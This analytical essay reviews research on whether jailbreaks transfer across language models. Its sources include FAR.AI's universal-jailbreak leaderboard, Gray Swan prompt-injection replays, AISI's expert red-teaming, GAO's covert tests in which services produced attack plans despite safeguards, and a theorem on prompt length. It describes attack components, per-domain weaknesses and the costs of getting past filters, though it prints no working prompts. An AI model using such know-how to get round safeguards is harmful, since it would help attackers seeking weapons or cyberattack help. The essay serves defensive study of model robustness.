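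Chang and colleagues came close to this with small open models. They started from 75 pretrained networks with a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. Networks trained on the same dataset differed in their random starting weights and in the order of the text. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each network, which differed only in the order of the safety training examples, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated how closely the refusal rates matched from prompt to prompt, correcting for the randomness of the answers.

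Of the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, the last column of the table gives the percentage that the other model also failed to refuse at least that often.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation | Prompts that carry over (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety training | 0.984 | 75.0 |
| Also the pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9 |
| Also the pretraining dataset | 0.779 | 58.7 |

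Changing the dataset made little more difference than a new training run did. This weakens the idea that overlapping web text is the main reason the same jailbreaks work on separately built models. But many of the 25 datasets are collections of web pages filtered in different ways, so a model trained on text from another source might differ more.

Much of the remaining agreement seems to arise because some jailbreaks are strong and some requests are easy to get past any model. One part of the test combined 300 requests with 91 jailbreak templates, so Chang and colleagues could subtract the average effect of each template and each request. After the subtraction, the correlation between models from the same pretraining run was 0.53 higher than between models from different runs on the same data, up from 0.21 higher before. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the correlation between separate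 runs must have fallen below about 0.5.

Chance has a large effect on which jailbreaks break a model. When two models were trained on the same data in separate runs, the same template was the most successful on both in only 27% of pairs. If a jailbreak works on one company's model and fails on another's, the companies' practices may not be the reason, because two models with the same data and safety training can differ in the same way.

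The experiment is limited evidence about jailbreaks of commercial models. The models are tiny by current standards, and Chang and colleagues counted all answers that weren't refusals, whether or not they were harmful. Their automated judge also missed many refusals, and the average non-refusal rate fell from 53% to 28% after a correction based on human labels. Still, people who labeled the answers of four of the models found the same kind of gap between runs.

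Chang and colleagues also replaced the refusal examples for three of the networks, and the gap between runs stayed almost the same (0.178, compared with 0.175). But all their models learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization. To test the paradigm itself, researchers would have to keep the data fixed and change the method, for example by teaching refusal from the start of pretraining. They would also need several runs of each version, since a single pair of models could differ by chance. This is feasible at a billion parameters, but the computing required grows quickly with model size. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 hours on an A100 data-center graphics processor.

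## How much developers differ when given the same attacks

Several teams have sent identical attacks to rival companies' models to compare how often they succeed. In a July 2026 test by FAR.AI, hundreds of attacks reliably broke two companies' leading models, and none reliably broke those of the other two companies. The fourth premise of the argument from transfer says that differences in developers' practices hardly affect whether attacks work. If that were true, the same attacks would succeed about as often on every company's models.

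### Four products, 1,500 attacks

Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They divided known jailbreaks into 67 components, such as personas, claims of authority and simple encodings, and built 1,500 fixed attacks from them. A program chose components at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose them for the other 500. Neither set was tailored to a particular model.

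The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests in each domain were technically specific, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. An attack that passed the last round counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

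| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries (of 360) | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An attack counts in the first two rows if it was universal in at least one domain. By that standard, 77% of the expert's attacks worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of the expert's attacks and the random-search attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93.

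The last row shows that a model's refusals of plain requests are a poor measure of its resistance to attack. Without a jailbreak, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave harmful help with only one of the 360 requests, even with ten tries at each. An inability to recognize harmful requests doesn't explain Gemini's and Grok's failures either. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests, the result was "harmful" for all 360 with Gemini and for 359 with Grok, although these counts include attempts that the models or their filters refused.

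The gap doesn't depend on a single release. Two weeks earlier, the researchers had also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. F5, a security company, also placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own security ranking in *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026). Still, each test measures a product on a particular date. According to F5 (2026), Anthropic added a new classifier for cybersecurity prompts on July 1, less than two weeks before FAR.AI tested Fable 5.

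### Could the judge explain the gap?

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer for compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal, and how many harmful details it contained from a checklist written for that request. An answer had to pass all three tests.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the judge by labeling 600 answers. The judge's labels matched their first labels on 86.0% of the answers. The team then relabeled only the 84 answers that didn't match, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Measured against the final labels, the judge was right on 89.0% of the answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of those that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

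Because the judge missed far more jailbreaks than it invented, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Suppose an attack truly works on 90% of requests. With these error rates, its average measured success rate would be

$$0.764 \times 0.90 + 0.023 \times 0.10 \approx 69\%,$$

which is below the 75% bar. The real effect is probably smaller. For the two vulnerable models, the team checked about equal numbers of answers that the judge had called successes and failures. A very strong attack produces few judged failures, so there are fewer places for missed jailbreaks to hide.

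A more serious possibility is that the judge missed successful attacks on Claude and GPT. Timm and colleagues say that the judge's error rates don't affect comparisons between models, but they could measure the share of missed jailbreaks only for Gemini and Grok. In random samples of 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the final labels included no jailbreaks. The judge is therefore unlikely to have missed many successes on those models, though a sample of 100 could easily miss a few strong attacks among 1,500.

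The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful instructions were correct. Some may have been useless, but the gap would disappear only if nearly all the successful attacks on Grok and Gemini had produced useless answers.

### What the prices mean

FAR.AI expresses its results as prices. Random search cost about $58 for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok 4.5 and $278 for each on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For Claude and GPT that would mean dividing by zero, so the researchers calculated a lower bound instead. If a search finds nothing, they can be 95% confident that the expected number of finds in a search of that size is below

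$$-\ln(0.05) \approx 3.$$

Calculating the price as if the search had found three jailbreaks gives a lower bound of about $14,200. The bound is the same wherever random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. It depends on the size of the test, so it can't show whether Claude is harder to break than GPT, or how far the price for either exceeds it.

Comparing $58 with $14,200 also mixes two calculations. The $14,200 lower bound comes from a more detailed estimate of what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably. By that estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini in the four domains where search succeeded. The bound is therefore about 70 to 140 times the price for Grok and 24 to 46 times that for Gemini. The gap is still large, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a spread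 of "over a hundredfold", which holds on this measure only for Grok's two cheapest domains. The same announcement gives a price of $24 for Grok in cybersecurity, where the detailed estimate is $206.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues recommend using the prices to compare models, not to estimate what a real attack would cost.

### Strong in biology, weak in chemistry

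Some of the largest differences were within companies. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but it found them for every other domain on both Gemini and Grok. The table compares these results with how often each company's API (the service programs use to send requests to a model) blocked plain requests before the model wrote anything. The last two columns give the detailed price estimates.

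| Domain | Claude: blocked (%) | GPT: blocked (%) | Gemini: blocked (%) | Grok: blocked (%) | Gemini: price | Grok: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100 | 1 | 1 | 39 | $307 | $102 |
| Biological | 100 | 90 | 99 | 82 | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100 | 11 | 0 | 6 | $393 | $136 |
| Explosives | 100 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $316 | $164 |
| Cyber | 100 | 88 | 0 | 0 | $581 | $206 |

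Comparing two domains on one model isolates causes better than comparing two companies, because the network, developer and training approach stay the same. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's API blocked 99% of plain biology requests and 1% of chemistry requests, and only the chemistry safeguards failed. The way the model was built therefore can't by itself explain why attacks worked in chemistry but not in biology.

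Comparing two versions of Grok supports the same conclusion. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. SpaceXAI had evidently improved its defenses for biology but not for the other domains.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI gave The Cognitive Revolution two kinds of explanation, one of which is developers' priorities. Developers started with biology, their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year of testing and revision before they work well. Gleave suspects that chemical, nuclear and explosive risks never became a top priority at some companies.

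The other explanation is that biology may be easier to defend. Experts have published a fairly clear scale from harmless school biology to questions a model should never answer. International conventions already list chemical weapons agents by name, so the sensitive knowledge in chemistry is mostly about manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses. A company can also refuse far more biology questions than necessary without losing much revenue. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system diverted the question to a weaker model. Equally broad restrictions would be expensive in cybersecurity, because malicious code resembles the ordinary programming that customers pay for.

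This second explanation can't account for the whole gap. Even an attack that worked on every technical request counted as universal only if it also worked on half of the requests that openly stated a harmful purpose, and refusing those requests blocks no legitimate use. None of the four models answered any of them without a jailbreak, but Gleave saw little sign that they were harder to jailbreak than the technical ones. Developers may see little point in defending against stated intentions, since an attacker can leave them out, but Gleave thinks models could do much better at noticing them, especially in long conversations.

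The judge may also have made biology look better defended than it was, because it missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity. However, it missed 27% in explosives, where many attacks still passed the 75% bar, and it identified ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3.

In the latest figures for Google, biology doesn't look safer than chemistry. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Its November 2026 estimates for Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for chemical weapons was 1.4%, so the companies still differ. These rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts, because a single successful attempt is much easier than a universal jailbreak.

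### Attacks that transfer in one direction

Differences between developers also affected which attacks transferred when Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks from Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition on other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

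Models between these extremes followed the same pattern. Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they worked 1 to 5% of the time. Apart from Opus's own attacks, only Sonnet's worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. Sonnet comes from the same company, so the two models may share particular weaknesses. But Sonnet was also the second most robust model in the competition, so its attacks may have been stronger.

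Attacks can transfer more often in one direction than the other because one model is more resistant. Suppose ten attacks have strengths from 1 to 10, and an attack works on any model whose resistance is lower than the attack's strength. Eight of the attacks break a model with resistance 2, and two break a model with resistance 8. Both attacks that break the stronger model also break the weaker one, a transfer rate of 100%. Only two of the eight attacks that break the weaker model also break the stronger one, a rate of 25%.

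The competition's results suggest that the models are vulnerable to similar kinds of attack, but that developers differ greatly in how strong an attack has to be. The results would look different if each model had its own unrelated flaws, since little would then transfer in either direction, or if every developer's models were equally resistant, since transfer would then be about as common in both directions. The shared vulnerability supports the idea of a common weakness and so favors the argument from transfer, but the differences between developers count against the argument's fourth premise.

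The simple model fits the attacks from Opus surprisingly well. It predicts that they should all work on weaker models, except when randomness in a model's answers makes one fail. They worked on other companies' models about as reliably as attacks on the Claude and GPT models did when Gray Swan repeated them on the same model.

The techniques that worked, however, varied between model families. Relative to other techniques, forged formatting was more effective against Claude and GPT than against open models. A company's ranking can also change with the type of attack. Grok 4 was among the more robust models in the replays, alongside OpenAI's, but the later Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models FAR.AI tested. Resisting hidden instructions in a web page evidently doesn't guarantee resisting a user who asks for help with a weapon.

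Dziemian and colleagues found that general ability explained little of the variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between ability and vulnerability was weak and not statistically significant. The researchers think a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more.

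Participants were free to choose which models to attack, so unequal effort could distort the comparison. The organizers hid the models' names and showed the models in a different order to each participant. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers wasn't clearly related to the success rate. The replays also put some models at a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the replayed attacks and Gemini 3 Pro on 16%, but the collection included attacks made for the older model and none made for the newer one.

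### Smaller differences in a broader test

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much narrower gap between companies when they tested a wider range of harmful requests, including sexual content as well as cybersecurity. They optimized prompts on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and sent the optimized prompts unchanged to other models. For the open models in the table, they also reported how often the prompts worked before optimization. The transfer rates are averages for two types of optimized prompt, and all figures are percentages.

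| Target | Before optimization | After optimization on Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 21.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 18.8 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 9B (Google) | 15.7 | 43.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.1 | 44.4 |
| Yi 6B (01.AI) | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 35.4 | 60.6 |

The highest transfer rate is about three times the lowest. On the open models, optimization added 20 to 28 percentage points, with no sign of an extra advantage on models from Alibaba, which also developed the source model. The two most vulnerable open models were also the two on which the original prompts worked best, so much of the difference between these developers' models existed before optimization.

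The closed models had lower rates, but Wu and colleagues warn that they didn't isolate the cause, which could be filters, size or better refusal training. The type of request may help explain why even Claude's rate was about 21%. A filter designed to stop weapons instructions might not block many of the milder requests in this test. Developers may differ most in areas where some have invested heavily, and much less elsewhere.

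### One template, before and after

A third kind of comparison follows the same companies over time. In 2026, an independent researcher put 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks into a single jailbreak template and sent them to 23 models from seven companies, not including OpenAI. An answer counted as a success only if the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave it the maximum score for harmfulness. The table gives success rates for an older and a newer model from each of six companies, with reasoning off or at its minimum.

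| Company | Older model | Success rate (%) | Newer model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 99.4 | Kimi K3 | 20.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 Fast | 17.3 | Grok 4.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4 |

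The template worked almost perfectly on older models from five of these companies, but its success rate on newer models ranged from 0 to 99.4%. The newer models came from the same training paradigm, which suggests that a flaw in the paradigm doesn't by itself explain the older models' results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also gave no fully harmful answers. The only success on Muse Spark was probably a mistake by the judge.

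Grok 4.5 shows the limits of testing a single template. It resisted this one completely with reasoning off and gave one harmful answer with reasoning on, but FAR.AI found hundreds of other attacks that worked on it. The researcher began reporting the template to the affected companies in September 2025, and SpaceXAI may have blocked it specifically.

### Refusal training or external safeguards?

Developers can improve both refusal training and external safeguards, such as filters, while keeping the shared recipe, but only refusal training changes the network itself. If attacks fail on Claude because of filters, its network might be as vulnerable as Gemini's.

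In FAR.AI's tests, Claude Fable 5's API blocked every plain request in all five domains. Many of the attacks may never have reached the model itself either, so the results can't show how it would have answered them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked only 1% of plain chemistry requests and 8% of plain explosives requests, yet no attack was universal in either domain. Input blocking therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, unless the filter recognized jailbreaks much better than plain requests. The remaining explanations are refusal training and the monitors that can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it, but the data can't distinguish between them.

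Filters probably matter more for GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity, where the API blocked 88% of plain requests. The model had refused only 59% of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks. Those attacks differed from FAR.AI's, but the low refusal rate suggests that without safeguards outside the model, FAR.AI would have found a universal jailbreak.

For Gemini, the contrast between biology and chemistry suggests that filters are the explanation, since the share of requests blocked differed along with the result, at 99% in biology and 1% in chemistry. But Google may also have trained the model more thoroughly to refuse biology requests. A filter that blocks some plain requests may not be much use against an attack. Grok's API blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak it. In the test of one template, the APIs for Grok models blocked 30 to 41% of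 the plain requests but none of the same requests inside the template.

Two other models in that test provide evidence for the effect of refusal training. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no fully harmful answers, and its API returned no empty responses, which usually indicate an outside block. The simplest explanation is that the model itself refused, though a filter could have replaced its answers with ordinary-looking refusals. With Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's API blocked all 179 jailbreak attempts when reasoning was on and 114 when it was off. At most one of the other 65 succeeded, so something other than the API's filter stopped the rest.

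Refusal training can help even without filters. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes failed to transfer to six open models trained with preference optimization. But refusal training hasn't made leading open models secure. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI tests every major open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left these models out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. It also explains in *Security Stress Test*, its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that developers of open models can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

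Gleave has also tested closed models with their external safeguards removed and says that the best of them have become hard to jailbreak. According to Gleave, how much each layer of defense contributes depends heavily on how well a company builds it. Any one layer, built well, might stop 80% or more of attacks, but the layers tend to fail on the same ones. Gleave's first choice would be a monitor that reads both the model's reasoning and its answer, because a jailbroken model usually still describes in its reasoning what it is about to do. The second would be to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which improves its decisions and gives the monitor more to read.

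Outsiders could better separate the effects of a model and its filters if companies let them test each model with and without the filters. Until then, they can at least record where each refusal comes from. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index in December, distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model.

### The same report, different answers

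Companies also differ in how they respond to vulnerability reports. Gleave said that FAR.AI had reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak to one developer and received the reply, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap." Another developer, shown the same kind of output, treated it as "P0", the highest level of urgency. These responses can be reversed for a different type of output, so the difference isn't simply that one company cares and the other doesn't.

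This is direct evidence that developers' practices can determine how long a weakness lasts. Two companies learn of similar jailbreaks, and one starts work on a fix immediately while the other doesn't plan one. A later test would find the attack working only on the second company's models, even if both companies' models had been equally vulnerable at first. The second company may have had good reasons, such as judging that the answers contained nothing dangerous or that the same information was easy to find elsewhere. In that case, part of the measured difference between companies is a disagreement about which answers are harmful.

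Gleave would like developers to publish the scales they use to rate jailbreaks, so that outsiders can see where developers disagree, and to share their datasets of requests that a model should refuse. Companies already publish their general methods but usually not the examples. Gleave thinks sharing these privately would have little downside, although a public list of the most dangerous biology questions could help an attacker.

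Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It resembles CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws, and grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. A shared scale could help two companies that received the same report agree on how serious it was, though each would still decide how quickly to fix the problem.

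## What stays breakable in the best-defended models

Good practice might remove the weakness that rival models share, or only make it harder to exploit. In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, and no attack reliably broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. But the test can't settle the question, because FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a model's replies and try something else. British government testers who work this way have broken every system they tried, though the time they need has grown from minutes to hours.

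### Two years of universal jailbreaks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research on more than 30 systems. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, but it didn't run every kind of test on every system, so it may have broken fewer than 30. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

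AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The table combines figures from the report with figures from *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by Xander Davies of AISI.

| What AISI compared | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
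| Recent models from different companies, on biology | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biology | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |

An existing public jailbreak was enough for the ten-minute result in the first row, while the seven-hour result required a new one. AISI doesn't name the two systems. If different companies made them, part of the 40-fold increase could be a difference between companies rather than progress over time. Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric". Both times are also for specialists, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

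The last row best isolates the effect of practice because both cases involve the same network and company. The company had made attacks on one subject about 30 times harder and left others easy. AISI's explanation, much like Gleave's, is that companies aim some monitors at a single kind of misuse and that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend. Even within a well-defended subject, AISI found some harmful requests that a model answered without a jailbreak.

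AISI has seen little sign that models become harder to jailbreak simply by getting smarter. Davies recalled that people once expected this, since a smarter model might recognize what an attacker was doing. In a competition AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Greater ability can also help the attacker, who may converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them.

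AISI's perfect record is less informative than these times. Suppose a tester has a fixed chance of finding a jailbreak in each hour of work. A tester who never gives up will eventually break both a model with a high hourly chance and one with a chance 40 times lower, and will report 100% success on both. The record therefore shows that no company had made its product too hard for a small expert team to break, but not that the products were similarly weak.

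An automated test of more models produced a similar pattern. In 2025, PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI models, attacked 41 models with a program that adapts to its target. The program had a 100% success rate on 37 of them, but the number of attempts it needed varied more than 300-fold. Because it wrote new text for each model, the test shows that the weakness recurs across models, not that the same attack transfers between them. A longer run might have broken the other four. An automated attacker may be able to make several hundred extra attempts with little effort, unless the developer notices them and closes the account.

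Automated attacks have also beaten strong filters: in February 2026, AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The GAO's covert tests

AISI works with the companies whose models it tests and helps them fix what it finds. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its staff tried to get help with one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

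In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released publicly in November 2026, all four services tested produced attack plans, each in under 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible based on its own research and surveillance and interviews with experts. In each case, the prompts triggered safeguards, such as refusals, deleted text or suspended accounts, but the testers got around them with common techniques. The services evidently flagged some of the requests as dangerous but still produced the plans.

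The four successes aren't evidence of transfer. GAO randomly assigned each service to one scenario (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026), so the testers couldn't have sent the same full set of prompts to all four. GAO doesn't report in its summary whether the two services with the same scenario received the same wording. It also identified the services only by letter in its results, and the 12-hour figure is only an upper limit, so the results can't show which company's safeguards were stronger.

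The bombing plans are compatible with FAR.AI's result for explosives, where no attack was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two services that produced the plans could have been Gemini and Grok. Even if they weren't, GAO probably tested earlier versions, and its task was easier. GAO's testers could adjust their prompts for hours and needed only one usable plan, while an attack in FAR.AI's test had to work unchanged on three-quarters of 72 requests. A product can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still fail against a patient person with a single goal.

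GAO says the information in the plans wasn't new. The services saved time by assembling within hours what might otherwise take weeks or months to put together.

### A proof that a prompt exists

Breaking earlier models doesn't prove that the next one will break. But Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, that under certain assumptions, if a model retains any tendency toward a behavior, some prompt will bring it out.

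They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. A score between $-1$ and $+1$ rates how well each sentence behaves. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
2. After any prompt whatever, the bad source's average score is no higher than some negative number $\gamma$.
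3. The two sources remain distinguishable. On average, each further sentence written by the bad source is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by more than $\beta$ on a logarithmic scale.

Then for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

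The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is writing, much like the account of many-shot prompting in which each example shifts the model's estimate of who is speaking. Each sentence in the style of the bad source adds more than $\beta$, on average, to the log odds that the bad source is writing. A long enough prompt can therefore overcome any starting weight on the bad source except zero.

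The formula gives surprisingly short prompts. If $\beta$ is 5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the bad source has a weight $\alpha$ of one in a billion, the prompt needs about five sentences. If safety training makes the bad source another billion times rarer, it needs about nine. The initial values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not extreme. A weight of one in a billion makes $\log(1/\alpha)$ 20.7, and Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with Meta's Llama models that $\log(1/\alpha)$ might be between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20.

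Other common precautions also force the attacker to write a longer prompt, but they don't make the attack impossible. If a company puts safety instructions before the user's text, the prompt length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If it generates $n$ answers and shows only the best-behaved one, that length grows by $\log n / \beta$ sentences. With $\beta$ at 5, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds less than a sentence and a half. In a conversation, the model's refusals strengthen the good source, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt.

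Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned one copy to be disagreeable and used it to write prompts for the ordinary chat version. The chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences of prompting, close to the predicted length. Disagreeableness is a much milder failing than giving weapons advice, and the fine-tuned copy was only a stand-in for a bad source inside the original.

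The same experiments suggest how the shared recipe could contribute to the problem. The estimate of $\beta$ was about five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback may make bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, so that each sentence of a hostile prompt has more effect.

### Why the theorem sets no price

The theorem gives the length of a prompt but places no limit on how long it takes to find one. The proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from the bad source $P_-$, which an attacker normally can't access in isolation. An attacker without a good substitute has to search, and the number of possible five-sentence prompts is astronomically large. That search could take ten minutes for one model and ten years for another with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

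It also covers only the model's own output, so it leaves out filters, which can block the prompt or the answer, and the company's ability to close the account of someone still searching for a prompt that works. The score measures behavior rather than accuracy, and a prompt that makes a model willing to describe a weapon can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

The assumptions may fail too. Any model can be written as a mixture of a worse source and a better one, but the theorem requires the worse source to stay bad after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the better one at any length. Wolf and colleagues found that Llama models' internal activity separates well-behaved from badly behaved text, which suggests the mixture may be realistic, but they leave open how well it describes real models. Ackerman and Panickssery's defense against many-shot prompting may be a counterexample,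 because on most of their datasets, at the lengths they could test, further examples had stopped adding to the evidence for a harmful speaker.

The proof does not depend on how a developer trains the model. If a company taught refusal from the start of pretraining and the resulting model still met the three assumptions, the theorem would still apply. The theorem therefore supports the idea that all companies' models share a weakness, but it gives little support to the claim that the current training recipe causes it.

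### Does defense have the advantage?

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution about a change of mind. Gleave now leans toward thinking that defenders have the advantage, but still expects that enough effort will break any model. These views are compatible if "advantage" refers to how much effort each side needs.

Much of what Gleave described in the interview favors the defender, including stronger refusals in the best closed models and layers of safeguards that might each stop 80% of attacks. If three such layers failed independently, $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of attacks would get through, compared with 20% if they all failed on the same attacks. Since Gleave thinks the layers' failures overlap, the true figure is probably in between. An attacker who can make thousands of attempts would get through at either rate, but at the lower rate they would fail more often first, giving the company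 more chances to notice.

Davies is less optimistic than Gleave. Each time defenders made progress, AISI's team developed more sophisticated attacks, and Davies thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers. Davies and Gleave could both be right about the present, since Davies also accepts that some safeguards have improved a great deal. They would disagree about the future if Gleave expects the effort needed to attack models to keep rising faster than the effort needed to defend them. Automation makes this harder to predict, because seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle if every new model requires it again, but a much smaller one if the expert can use that time to build a tool that attacks the next model without help.

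Safeguards can be worth having even if they are only a temporary obstacle. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so models without good safeguards will eventually have the same dangerous abilities as today's best-defended ones. Strong safeguards on the leading models give people time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

### What each remedy changes

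Filters and monitors leave the network and the training recipe unchanged, and they are the easiest remedy to aim at one subject. Companies can also suspend accounts, but GAO's testers triggered suspensions and still got their plans, so suspensions help only if detection is quick and thorough. None of these measures protects a model whose weights are public. According to Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can also cheaply train the refusals away.

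More refusal training changes the network but uses the same basic training method. OpenAI used it to make GPT-6 Astra refuse far more cybersecurity jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI also says that the improvement extends to longer sequences of steps, and that it reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that Astra resists them. These reruns protect against known attacks, like the public one that AISI used in its ten-minute test, but the attack that succeeded in the seven-hour test was new. Extra training makes a model refuse more often when being helpful conflicts with being harmless, but it doesn't remove the conflict. OpenAI can even adjust the balance between the two for individual users, and has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from people OpenAI has flagged as high risk.

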